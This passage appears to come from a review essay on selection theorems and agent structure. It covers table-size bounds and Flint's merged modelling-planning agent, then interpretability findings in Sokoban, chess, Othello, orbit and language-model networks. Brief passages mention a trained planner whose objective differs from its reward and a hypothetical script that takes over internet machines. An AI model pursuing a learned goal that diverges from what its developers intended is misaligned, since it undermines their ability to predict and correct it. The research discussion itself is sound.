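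- a measure of how well a policy has performed by time $t$ across all the environments;
- the length of each policy's description;
- a function, $\text{struct}(\pi)$, for the degree of agent structure in a policy $\pi$, from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent.

Let $\delta$ be the amount by which a policy's performance falls short of the ideal. Altair keeps only the policies whose shortfall at time $t$ is at most $\delta$ and whose description is at most $n$ bits long. The hope is to find a function $\epsilon$ such that every remaining policy satisfies

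$$\text{struct}(\pi) \ge 1 - \epsilon(t, \delta, n),$$

with $\epsilon$ falling to zero as $t$ grows and $\delta$ shrinks. (Altair's post has $\delta$ growing in this limit, which must be a slip.) Altair expects planners to pull ahead of simple heuristics over longer runs, and expects a stricter performance requirement or a shorter permitted length to exclude more policies that lack agent structure. The permitted length can't fall below the length of an actual agent's program, or the filter would exclude the agents too.

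With such a function, someone who knew a network's size, running time and score could calculate the minimum agent structure it must have. Nobody can do this yet, because $\text{struct}$ is defined only at its two end points. This makes the idea a programme for finding a conjecture, so Altair doesn't call it a conjecture, and Dovetail calls it a "pre-formal" one.

Agent structure is still undefined, so someone could make the theorem true but worthless by defining the term as whatever short, successful policies have in common. Altair hopes instead that a natural standard of performance will single out a structure nobody specified in advance, much as Claude Shannon derived his measure of information from three intuitive requirements. The result would be convincing only if the structure resembled what people already recognise as an agent. Altair acknowledges that it might not, since some group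 of policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure, or agent structure might turn out to be formally undecidable.

### The look-up table

The cap on length is there to exclude tables. Suppose an agent receives one of two observations at each step and then chooses one of two actions. For step 20 alone, a table needs a row for each of the $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of observations. For all 20 steps, it needs 2,097,150 rows. If the rows are in a fixed order, the table only has to store the actions, at one bit each, so it takes up about 2.1 million bits.

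A planner written in 100 lines of 40 characters takes up 32,000 bits, about a sixty-fifth the size of the table. For 30 steps, the table grows to more than 2 billion bits, while the planner's code stays the same length. A cap of 100,000 bits would therefore exclude both tables but not the planner.

*Ruling out lookup tables* extends this argument to compressed tables. Suppose a table has $m$ entries, counting both inputs and outputs, and the $i$-th distinct entry appears $n_i$ times. Even with the best possible code for the entries, the table takes up at least

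$$L = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{m}{n_i}$$

bits. For example, a program of a million bits appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of whatever string it receives. If all the inputs and outputs are different, a table with 63,000 entries would already need about a million bits. A tester who has seen the right answer for more than 31,500 inputs can therefore conclude that the program is not a table. The program might still compute some other function that happens to agree on those inputs.

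This bound assumes that the table stores its inputs. For the 20-step agent, the bound is about 50 million bits if the two actions are equally common. If the table's rows are in a fixed order, it needs only 2.1 million bits. Both figures grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the general argument still holds.

A reader objected that programs can mix calculation with looking things up. To square the last digit of a number, for instance, a program might isolate the digit and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. The author replied that isolating the digit already captures something important about the function. That is fair, but ruling out a pure table still leaves a wide range of possibilities. The post describes its result as a very weak selection theorem.

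### Why a short program need not be an agent

There are $2^{2{,}097{,}150}$ possible policies for the 20-step agent and fewer than $2^{32{,}001}$ programs of 32,000 bits or less, so almost no policy has a program that short. A policy that does have one must be highly regular. If it also performs well in many environments, its regularity is presumably related to how those environments work, and a general method for finding plans is one way to exploit how they work.

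The wall-following rule, however, is shorter than any planner and never fails in mazes without loops. Altair proposes widening the class of environments until such rules fail, but nobody has shown that, for a wide enough class, the shortest successful program is a planner rather than a larger collection of rules.

Limiting only the program's length would also allow a very short program that tries every possible plan in a simulation and picks the best. With two actions and two observations, there are four possibilities at each step, so the program would have to consider about 1.1 trillion 20-step futures before its first move. This is not what Wentworth means by search, and no physical agent could plan far ahead this way. A limit on computing time would exclude this program, but that limit alone would favour the table, which needs only one look-up per step. Any realistic version of the theorem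 probably needs both limits.

### Proofs for finite machines

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* contains the best example of a proof about structure. It assumes that each policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its history and goal one symbol at a time. Each state has an assigned action, and the machine takes the action of the state it is in when it finishes reading.

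As the environments grow, a table of fixed size eventually does no better than its default action. Suppose a machine's performance grows faster than that of any single repeated action. It can't be a table, so at least two of its actions must each be the response to infinitely many different inputs. A machine with finitely many states can only manage this by going round loops as it reads. There must therefore be a loop on the way to each of these actions. (The post counts two distinct loops, though a machine that alternates between two actions can make do with one that passes through both.)

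This is a step from behaviour to structure, but a small one. For example, a robot could turn left whenever its latest reading shows an opening on the left and otherwise go forward. As a finite automaton, it has one internal state for "opening" and another for "wall", and it stays in either state for as long as the readings don't change. The robot therefore has the two loops, but it has no map, goal or search. The post says that the feature it has found is "a long way" from what would make a policy an agent.

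A similar result holds for machines with a stack, a pile of stored symbols from which the machine can read only the top one. Vardhan's *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* shows that an agent with finite memory can produce a behaviour exactly when all possible histories fall into a finite number of groups, such that the agent never again needs to distinguish between histories in the same group. No such agent can always tell whether it has made equal numbers of left and right turns, because in a large enough maze the difference could exceed any number it can store. This condition determines how much memory a behaviour needs but leaves open how the memory is organised.

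### Can modelling and planning be one process?

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint objected that a capable system might have no separate world model to find. He starts from an agent that first works out how likely various models of the world are and then improves its plan in light of them. He replaces it with an agent that begins with some plan and repeatedly samples a few models, checks how well each fits the data, and adjusts the plan a little to suit each model, with larger adjustments for models that fit better.

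Suppose a robot must choose where to wait for a parcel along a wall 8 metres long. The parcel will arrive at one end or the other, and according to the robot's records, the far end is three times as likely. The robot's penalty is the square of its distance from the parcel. An agent with separate parts would first conclude that the far end has a probability of 75%, then calculate that the best place to wait is 6 metres from the near end. Flint's agent repeatedly picks an end at random, checks it against the records, and shifts its planned position towards that end, three times as strongly if it is the far end. The shifts balance at 6 metres, where 3 times the 2 metres to the far end equals 1 times the 6 metres to the near end. If the shifts get smaller over time, the plan settles there. The 75% figure never appears in the agent's memory.

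Flint suspected that he could entangle the two processes further, until nobody could objectively say that the program was forming a world model. He later drew the stronger conclusion that every neatly separated agent has a tangled counterpart that ends up with the same plan, so the best agents can't all be neatly separated.

A reader asked whether the program still separates modelling from planning, and its current plan from the models. It seems to, at least in the simple version. One routine compares models with the records and another adjusts the plan, and an engineer could edit either without touching the other. But the program has no stored belief, so the example counts strongly against any definition of agent structure that requires one, and less strongly against the idea that successful agents have parts that do different jobs.

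Flint also noted that the merged agent generally needs more computation, so it is only as good as the original if computing time is ignored. He said it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate. One of his examples gives this idea some support. A computer sends out simple robots every day and makes more of whichever kinds did best the day before. This works, but slowly, and it is hard to say where the system's world model is. To speed it up, an engineer has the computer learn to predict how each kind of robot will perform, then search for kinds that it predicts will do well. The faster version has an obvious world model and search process. However, Flint suspects that this is just the architecture human engineers have settled on, and that natural processes might use others.

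### Stored plans

Flint also asked whether a single system that steers the world without a model or a plan would be enough for a disproof. In his most difficult example, someone discovers a serious flaw in Linux and writes a script to exploit it. Their computer waits 24 hours and then takes over machines across the internet. From outside, the computer seems to be pursuing a goal with great success, but it is only following stored steps.

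Adam Jermyn replied that the computer does not steer the world robustly. It succeeds only until someone fixes the flaw, whereas an agent that could plan would then look for another one. Thane Ruthenis made a similar point about thermostats. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room warm, but the interesting case is one that could do so while a hostile civilisation tried to cool the room. Wentworth told Ruthenis that he had always meant the premise to include robustness and had not noticed that Kwa's wording left it out.

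Eigil Rischel offered a different defence, arguing that hardly any possible states of a computer include a working exploit, so an explanation of why this one does has to include the programmer, who certainly has a world model. This is close to Garrabrant's point about where tables come from. Flint answered that hardly any arrangements of atoms are programmers either, and that a script is more likely to arise by chance than a person because it is much simpler. He is right about that, but scripts and programmers do not arise by chance, and which of them we find depends on the process that produced it.

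Jermyn's reply seems the better one, though it makes the conjecture harder to apply. Habits and memorised solutions look exactly like planning until something changes, and a tester can try only a limited number of changes. For example, a robot that has stored good responses to a thousand emergencies will pass every test drawn from those thousand.

The script also counts against Dovetail's hope that a negative answer would help with safety. Dovetail argues that if systems can perform reliably in many environments without being structured as agents, they are less dangerous, and that knowing how to build them would make safety easier to achieve. But the script causes harm without any agent structure, and a table copied from a harmful planner is just as harmful in every situation it covers. Systems without agent structure may well be less dangerous in unfamiliar situations, where a stored plan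 fails but a planner adapts.

### What the world-model theorems leave open

Richens and colleagues define an agent as any mapping from histories and goals to actions. A look-up table is such a mapping, so one with good enough entries satisfies the premises of their theorem.

The proof uses only a small part of the table. By Nayebi's count, the number of bets it requires is roughly the number of attempts in each bet, times the number of actions, times the square of the number of states. For 50 attempts, 5 actions and 20 states, that is 100,000 bets, and the observer looks only at the agent's first move in each. Someone could print these moves in a booklet, as 100,000 lines reading "left" or "right". An observer with the booklet could recover all 2,000 transition probabilities. For each one, the observer would find where the answers change and divide by 50.

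The booklet contains the information in a world model but has no part that predicts anything. The division that turns a change of answer into a probability is part of the observer's procedure. Richens and colleagues raise a similar worry about methods that train a second program to read a network's internal activity, since the model might then be in the network, in the second program or in both. Their own method doesn't involve training anything, but the booklet shows that some of the ambiguity remains.

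Later theorems don't remove it, because *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and Harwood and colleagues also work only from the agent's policy.

Nayebi's results about memory do concern something inside the agent, but the memory can be any summary of the history that the agent's choices depend on. A table with a row for every history trivially has the memory these results require.

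The same applies to what Nayebi calls informational modularity. Suppose a robot's tests fall into separate groups, some about whether a door is locked and others about whether a lift is working. If the robot has low regret overall, its memory must preserve the distinctions that each group depends on. Suppose lift tests make up a fifth of the total, the best bets win at least 75% of the time and the average regret is 0.01. Then when two histories call for opposite bets about the lift, the robot's memory can confuse them in at most 15% of the lift tests. If lift tests made up only a fiftieth, the bound would exceed 100%, so it would guarantee nothing.

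This does not imply separate modules for doors and lifts. The robot could store a single number from 0 to 3, one for each combination of the two facts. That number contains all the information needed for both groups of tests, but no part of it represents the lift alone. Nayebi also predicts that modular specialisation will emerge across AI architectures as systems become more capable. That may be right, but the theorem gives the prediction little support because it constrains only what the memory distinguishes, not how the memory is organised.

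### What would close the gap

A limit on length excludes the full table and favours a compressed one. The booklet has 50 lines for each transition, and for a reliable agent they always read "right" up to some point and "left" after it, so it is enough to store the position of the change. This shortens the booklet from 100,000 bits to 2,000 numbers of 6 bits each, or 12,000 bits. Each number is 50 times the estimated transition probability, so the compressed table is an explicit world model, which the agent consults whenever it bets.

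Even so, the agent does not need to plan. It chooses its first move by comparing the number in the bet with the number in its list, and after that it can wander at random between attempts. Compression has produced one of the three parts in Altair's picture of an agent, but not the planning module. Goals with deadlines would penalise the wandering, and limits on computing time would help to exclude slow alternatives such as Flint's merged agent. But a proof would also have to show that the fastest short program keeps its model separate from its search, which is the result Flint asked for.

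Another approach is to require success on goals the agent has never met. The theorem about finite automata also holds for a single fixed environment with an ever-growing set of goals, so a finite table fails there too. This covers the case that the world-model theorems leave open, but it establishes only the loops. It also requires infinitely many goals, and a developer can hold back only a finite number during training. Success on those makes memorisation unlikely but doesn't show what the agent does instead.

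The most direct approach is to change something inside the agent and see how its behaviour changes. Suppose the list gives 15 for a door, which corresponds to a probability of 0.3. If an experimenter changes the 15 to 30, the agent will bet as if the door opened with probability 0.6, and its other bets will stay the same. In the booklet, the same change in behaviour would take 15 separate edits, because no single line changes the probability. This distinguishes a model that the agent consults from information that an observer can only piece together.

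Richens and colleagues warn that evidence of this kind risks being circular, because assuming that an agent responds well to every such change is practically assuming that it has a causal world model. That is a problem for anyone who assumes the agent will respond well, but an experimenter who makes the change and records the result could find that it does or that it doesn't. The greater difficulty is practical, because the experimenter has to find what to edit in a trained network, whereas anyone can see which number to edit in the list.

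## What has been found inside trained systems?

Researchers have found internal models, and in a few cases planning, inside networks that nobody designed to have either. The models tend to cover only what the training score depended on, and a network can compute a good plan without acting on it. Most of these systems are too narrow to be evidence for or against the world-model theorems.

### Probes and interventions

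A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called *activations*. To find out what information the activations contain, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate program that tries to predict a fact from the activations alone. If a probe can predict the location of the exit from a maze-solver's activations, the activations contain that information. A *linear* probe only multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can do little computation of its own to derive the fact.

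A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers *intervene* by changing the activations and checking whether the network's behaviour changes to match, like the experimenter who changed the 15 to 30 in the robot's list.

### Planning in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small maze until every box is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by a model-free method, with no built-in way to predict what its moves would do.

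The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square, and it did far better than a probe that used the board itself. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a blocked route and formed a longer one. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate.

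The interventions used two sets of 200 levels, one for steering the agent and one for steering a box. Each level had a short route and a long one, and the agent normally chose the short one. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for a direction to the start of the long route. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns of similar size. Steering a box along the long route worked in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

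Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their interventions are good evidence that the agent they studied acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker because it consists mainly of examples.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network has 96 grids of numbers that match the board, and 59 of them store its plans. A high number on a square in a "down" grid, for example, means a box there will go down. Erasing what these 59 grids had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Certain weights extend a path one square at a time. When a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back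 along it and erase it.

These weights encode where a box ends up after a push, so they form part of a model of the game. But Wentworth's definition of a world model requires a separate part that takes a question about a move and returns a prediction, and the network seems to have no such part. Its knowledge of the game's rules is built into the way it extends plans. This makes it a real example of the tangled design that Alex Flint imagined, although its plan is easy to read.

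Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for good options. Its objective differs slightly from its training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the network's stored plans don't record their length. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because it builds each path from both ends, and the ends of a shorter path meet sooner. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

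The 2025 theorem doesn't predict the Sokoban results. It assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, but a Sokoban box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. It also assumes the agent can take on many kinds of goal, whereas the Sokoban agent has only one kind. The results therefore can't confirm the theorem, but they do show that model-free training can produce planning. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

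### A chess network that overrules itself

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, with the search switched off. The network processes a position once and picks a move. It is a transformer, the type used in language models, and it keeps a separate list of activations for each square of the board.

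The researchers took 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first. The important square was often the one where the player would move a piece after the opponent's reply. Replacing its activations in a middle layer typically had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the 61 squares not involved in the puzzle's key moves, the effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. A probe also predicted this later move with 92% accuracy.

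In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead, and evidence that it considers several lines of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. Nobody built look-ahead into the network, but it learned by imitating the moves that Leela's search preferred, so training rewarded it for agreeing with a program that looks ahead.

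The network can find a move by looking ahead and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead worked much as usual in these puzzles, but 87% of them required a sacrifice, and the last layers favour safe moves. When they weakened one of these safety preferences, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

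The search that Leela uses to generate its training targets would have put 93% of its weight on the right moves, so the score did not reward the mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that caution was sensible in the games the network trained on and carried over to rare positions where it is wrong. This weakens Dovetail's case for studying structure to predict behaviour on untried inputs, because someone who had found only the look-ahead would have mispredicted the network's move in all of these puzzles.

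### Belief states

A theory specifies in advance what researchers should find inside networks that predict sequences. Suppose a source repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit, and an observer starts reading at an unknown point. After reading 01, the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After reading 10, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next digit has a 50% chance of being 1. But the digit after that is certainly 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second. To predict later digits well, the observer must therefore distinguish the two cases.

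A *belief state* is the observer's set of probabilities for where the source is in its cycle. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sources of this kind and used linear probes to look for belief states. One source emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the recovered states matched distances between the true belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), but the $R^2$ for distances between next-digit predictions was only 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that it needed only for predicting later digits.

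This is perhaps the closest match between theory and experiment, and the network's task is the one the theory describes. But the task is very simple, and these probes didn't show that the network used the belief states.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for belief states in six open language models with up to about 9 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 random sources. They had newly designed 30 of these sources, so sequences from those 30 were probably not in the models' training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers overwrote the relevant activations with a suitable belief state, the models' predictions stayed about as accurate as before, but overwriting them with an unrelated one made the predictions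 much worse.

Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well, so the result applies to models already competent at the task. Even then, the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted only as accurately as a rule that uses the last three to five letters. The activations seem to contain more information than the output uses, as in the chess network. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), researchers hid a changing variable with eight possible values in ordinary-looking text. A model trained on the text tracked the variable with a noisier version of the ideal belief state.

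*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a network keeps separate beliefs about separate things. The researchers trained transformers on the joint output of simple machines that react to each other. If one machine has 3 possible hidden states and the other has 9, a joint belief about both takes 26 numbers, while two separate beliefs take 10. The transformers stored separate beliefs. When the researchers replaced the belief about one machine, the transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct predictions for the new belief, although the replacement did not work for every pair of machines they tried.

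Nayebi's theorem about informational modularity doesn't guarantee this kind of separation. A plausible reason for the separation here is that it saves space. The machines' hidden states can also stay independent given what an observer has seen, but merging some output symbols can destroy that independence, and the separation with it.

### Does a network that plays Othello know the board?

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs and flipping their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board or any rules. It had to continue each list with a legal move, but not necessarily a good one. Non-linear probes could recover the board from the model's activations, and editing those activations to represent a different board changed the moves it predicted.

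Linear probes did worse at first because researchers trained them to classify each disc as black or white. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the network instead records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" work well. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher has guessed the wrong description. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), even a network with a single layer learns to make legal moves about 95% of the time, and its layer encodes the board about as well as the first layer of larger networks.

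Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a different test. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and *fine-tuned* networks (trained them further) on a few labelled examples. A network that represents Othello games as boards should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, the networks often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to work out the next legal moves. They also cite other studies that found "bags of heuristics" in networks trained on Othello and arithmetic. These are collections of many narrow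 rules that together give mostly correct answers.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because probes measure what information a network has, while Vafa and colleagues measured how it generalises from a few new examples. The world-model theorems concern only information, so a network could satisfy all of them and still fail the generalisation test.

The networks also probably weren't competent enough for a necessity argument to apply. Vafa and colleagues counted how often a network's top choice was legal, which was about 90% of the time. A network can pick one legal move while ignoring most of the board, but it can't identify all the legal moves throughout a game that way, because two boards with the same legal moves now will often have different ones later, just as 01 and 10 led to different digits. One could test for this competence with pairs of games whose legal moves match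 now but differ after the same continuation. If a network gets nearly all such pairs right, its activations must distinguish the boards. If it gets them wrong, the necessity argument doesn't apply to it, and a poor model of the board is to be expected.

### Orbits without gravity

In the same paper's best-known negative result, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions. It predicted the next positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fit its answers. In Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The search produced a different, nonsensical formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include distance. A comparison model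 that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison may be a little unfair, since the transformer was given only positions and a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit. But neither fact would explain why distance is missing from the formulas.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own arbitrary symbol, so the transformer had to learn which symbols were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out a force. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

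What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two, they recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Two positions are enough to predict the next one using Newton's laws, but fitting an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did, takes more. The network given 100 positions also made better predictions, so selecting between the two networks on accuracy alone would have kept the one that fitted ellipses.

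The original orbit predictor doesn't meet the condition of the world-model theorems. It chooses no actions and has one task, in which planets don't affect one another, so every orbit is an ellipse. Kepler's description and Newton's give the same answer to every question in its training, so by Nayebi's principle that necessity is task-relative, it didn't need Newton's. One can check whether a system has met the condition by looking for a task where the two descriptions disagree, such as predicting a planet's motion after a passing star pulls it off its ellipse. If a network could predict the results of many such encounters and its activations still contained no information about forces, that would be a serious problem for the general idea behind the theorems, but the 2025 experiment showed nothing close to this.

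The result is still a useful warning to people who hope that networks trained to predict scientific data will discover the laws behind it. Near-perfect accuracy on the training task is not evidence that a network has done so.

### Reward or prediction?

A 2026 study, *Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, tested whether an agent learns a better internal model by pursuing rewards or by predicting what it will observe. Its simulated jet engine has two hidden properties: wear, which builds up slowly, and fouling, the dust and deposits that mask the wear until the agent orders a cleaning. Because the simulator records the true values of both, the researchers could check how much information a network held about each.

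A network trained by reward tracked the fouling, which its decisions depended on, and discarded the underlying wear. A network trained by prediction recovered the wear better but did not capture the fouling. The reward result is roughly what Nayebi's principle would suggest. It is less obvious why prediction should lose the fouling, since fouling affects the sensor readings. One possible reason is that the method used, JEPA, predicts a network's own summary of the observations rather than the raw readings, and that summary can leave things out.

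The best method was to train a network by prediction, freeze it, and then train a policy on top of it by reward. This earned as much reward as training by reward alone and preserved more information about wear. The result is slightly puzzling because the policy has to react to fouling but relied on a network that supposedly carried no information about it. Either the network kept some of that information or the policy could do well without it.

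The reward-trained agent is not a counterexample to the theorems, because it had one reward rather than a wide range of goals. A fairer test would add tasks that depend on wear, such as choosing which of two engines to send on a long flight, and check whether the agent could do them well while its network still contained no information about wear.

### Language-model agents

Language models now act as agents, but researchers know less about their internal models than about those of small game-playing systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, could reach a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, each shown to it in full as text. Its moves were less accurate in larger grids and in those with denser walls, but rotating or mirroring a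 grid made no significant difference.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. After the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. A planner aiming only for the goal would have ignored the key. The model may have learned from text that keys are worth having.

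Non-linear probes of the model's activations recovered plans several moves long and a coarse map showing roughly where the agent and the goal were. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the activations held less of the map, shorter plans, and more about the next move. The model's actions were broadly consistent with the decoded maps, but this is weaker evidence than an intervention would give.

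*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) examined an older model, Llama2-7B, that had been fine-tuned to carry out tasks in two simulated worlds. Linear probes could detect at each step whether the agent was on course to succeed. The agent often failed to use this information, and once it had gone wrong it tended to keep going wrong. In preliminary tests, shifting its activations in the direction associated with success improved its results.

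The map in the grid experiment was also in the prompt, so finding it in the activations shows that the model retained what it had read, not that it had learned how an environment works. To test the world-model theorems on such an agent, researchers would have to hide some fact about the environment, such as that "right" fails 30% of the time, and let the agent practise until it did well. They could then offer it the bets from the 2025 proof, on how many of its next ten attempts to move right would succeed. Its failure rate on those bets would show whether it met the theorem's condition, and probes and interventions could show whether it had stored the 30% figure.

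## Does it matter how the selection is done?

How a selection process works can matter a great deal, because two networks can have the same outputs and still differ almost completely inside. Most selection theorems leave the process out. In a review of *Selection Theorems*, DragonGod defends this omission, arguing that two processes are interchangeable if they have the same objective, the same candidates and the same "optimisation power". That would be right if all the best-scoring systems were alike. Otherwise, the result depends on the process's *inductive bias*, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that score equally well.

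### One picture, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing parents from 15 at a time. The researchers had to rearrange this network into regular layers, because gradient training failed to reproduce the skull in the original wiring, even though the bred network's weights draw it there. They then made the second network by giving the layered architecture random weights and using gradient training to copy the skull.

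Each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has no symmetry until its last layer. Changing one weight in the bred network can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it produces meaningless distortions.

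This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target, and its networks started small and grew. Visitors also chose among mutated offspring, which probably favoured networks whose mutations gave orderly results. Kumar and colleagues think the single fixed target is a more likely cause of the disorder than gradient training itself, and they expect evolution towards a fixed target to produce similar disorder. If they are right, DragonGod's view needs only a small change to include the whole history of objectives, not just the final one.

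Their evidence that large language models have the same problem is thin. In one example, with three trials of each version, GPT-3 (a 2020 model) added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese.

### Genomes and parameters

Gradient training adjusts a network's parameters directly. Evolution changes genomes at random, and selection acts on the animals that have grown from those genomes and learned during their lives.

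The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or at most 6 billion bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. That is less than one bit for every 10,000 connections, so the genome can't specify each one. It has to reuse instructions, as it does to build a left hand and a right hand. Gradient training can set every parameter separately, so it can learn the two halves of a skull as unrelated facts.

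The difference also weakens the analogy Soares drew between training and the evolution of people who want ice cream. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out that people are born with very few specific goals and learn most of their goals from feedback. Gradient training may therefore resemble a person's upbringing more than it resembles evolution. The ice cream example still shows that a selected system can want something other than what the process selected for, but it is poor evidence of how often gradient training will have this result.

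### Modularity

In *Evolution of Modularity*, Wentworth asks why living things are modular, or built from weakly interacting parts, when simulated evolution usually produces a mess. Flies show this modularity, since changing certain genes can turn their antennae into legs.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed an answer in 2005, after evolving logic circuits and small neural networks. The networks had a "retina" four pixels wide and two high, and had to report whether certain patterns, called objects, were present on both the left and the right. When this goal stayed fixed, the networks evolved tangled connections. When the goal kept switching between "left and right" and "left or right", they evolved a module for each side and a small final part that combined the modules' answers. Only the final part had to change at each switch. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular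 Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) models the effect mathematically and suggests why goals that vary in this way can speed up evolution.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved modular networks without changing the goal. On the same retina task, they ran 50 trials that selected only for performance and 50 that also selected for less wiring, though wiring counted only a quarter of the time. The first four rows below give the results after 25,000 generations. The last row comes from further trials that started with perfect-scoring networks and then changed the goal.

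| | Performance only | Performance and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns classified correctly (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity, $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with separate nodes that solve each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" (median) | 65 | 3 |

$Q$ is the share of connections that fall inside modules, minus the share expected by chance. With two modules of equal size, half the connections would fall inside them by chance, so a $Q$ of 0.42 would mean that 92% of connections are inside modules, and a $Q$ of 0.18 would mean that 68% are.

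Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at every combination of modularity and amount of wiring. They found perfect scorers at every level of modularity, so a theorem about perfect scorers could not have predicted how modular the evolved networks would be. Selection for performance alone often failed to produce a perfect network. Adding a penalty for wiring improved performance, probably partly because it left fewer connections to tune.

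Some of the extra modularity was unrelated to the task. The wiring cost also raised $Q$, though by less, when networks had to report whether any four pixels were on, a task that needs information from the whole retina and doesn't divide into parts.

In 2022, an AI Safety Camp team mentored by Wentworth and including Lucius Bushnaq tried to turn these findings into selection theorems for neural networks. They started from the idea that a network can adapt to a change of goal more easily if the change affects only one module. If that module holds a tenth of the parameters, the search for a new solution has a tenth as many dimensions.

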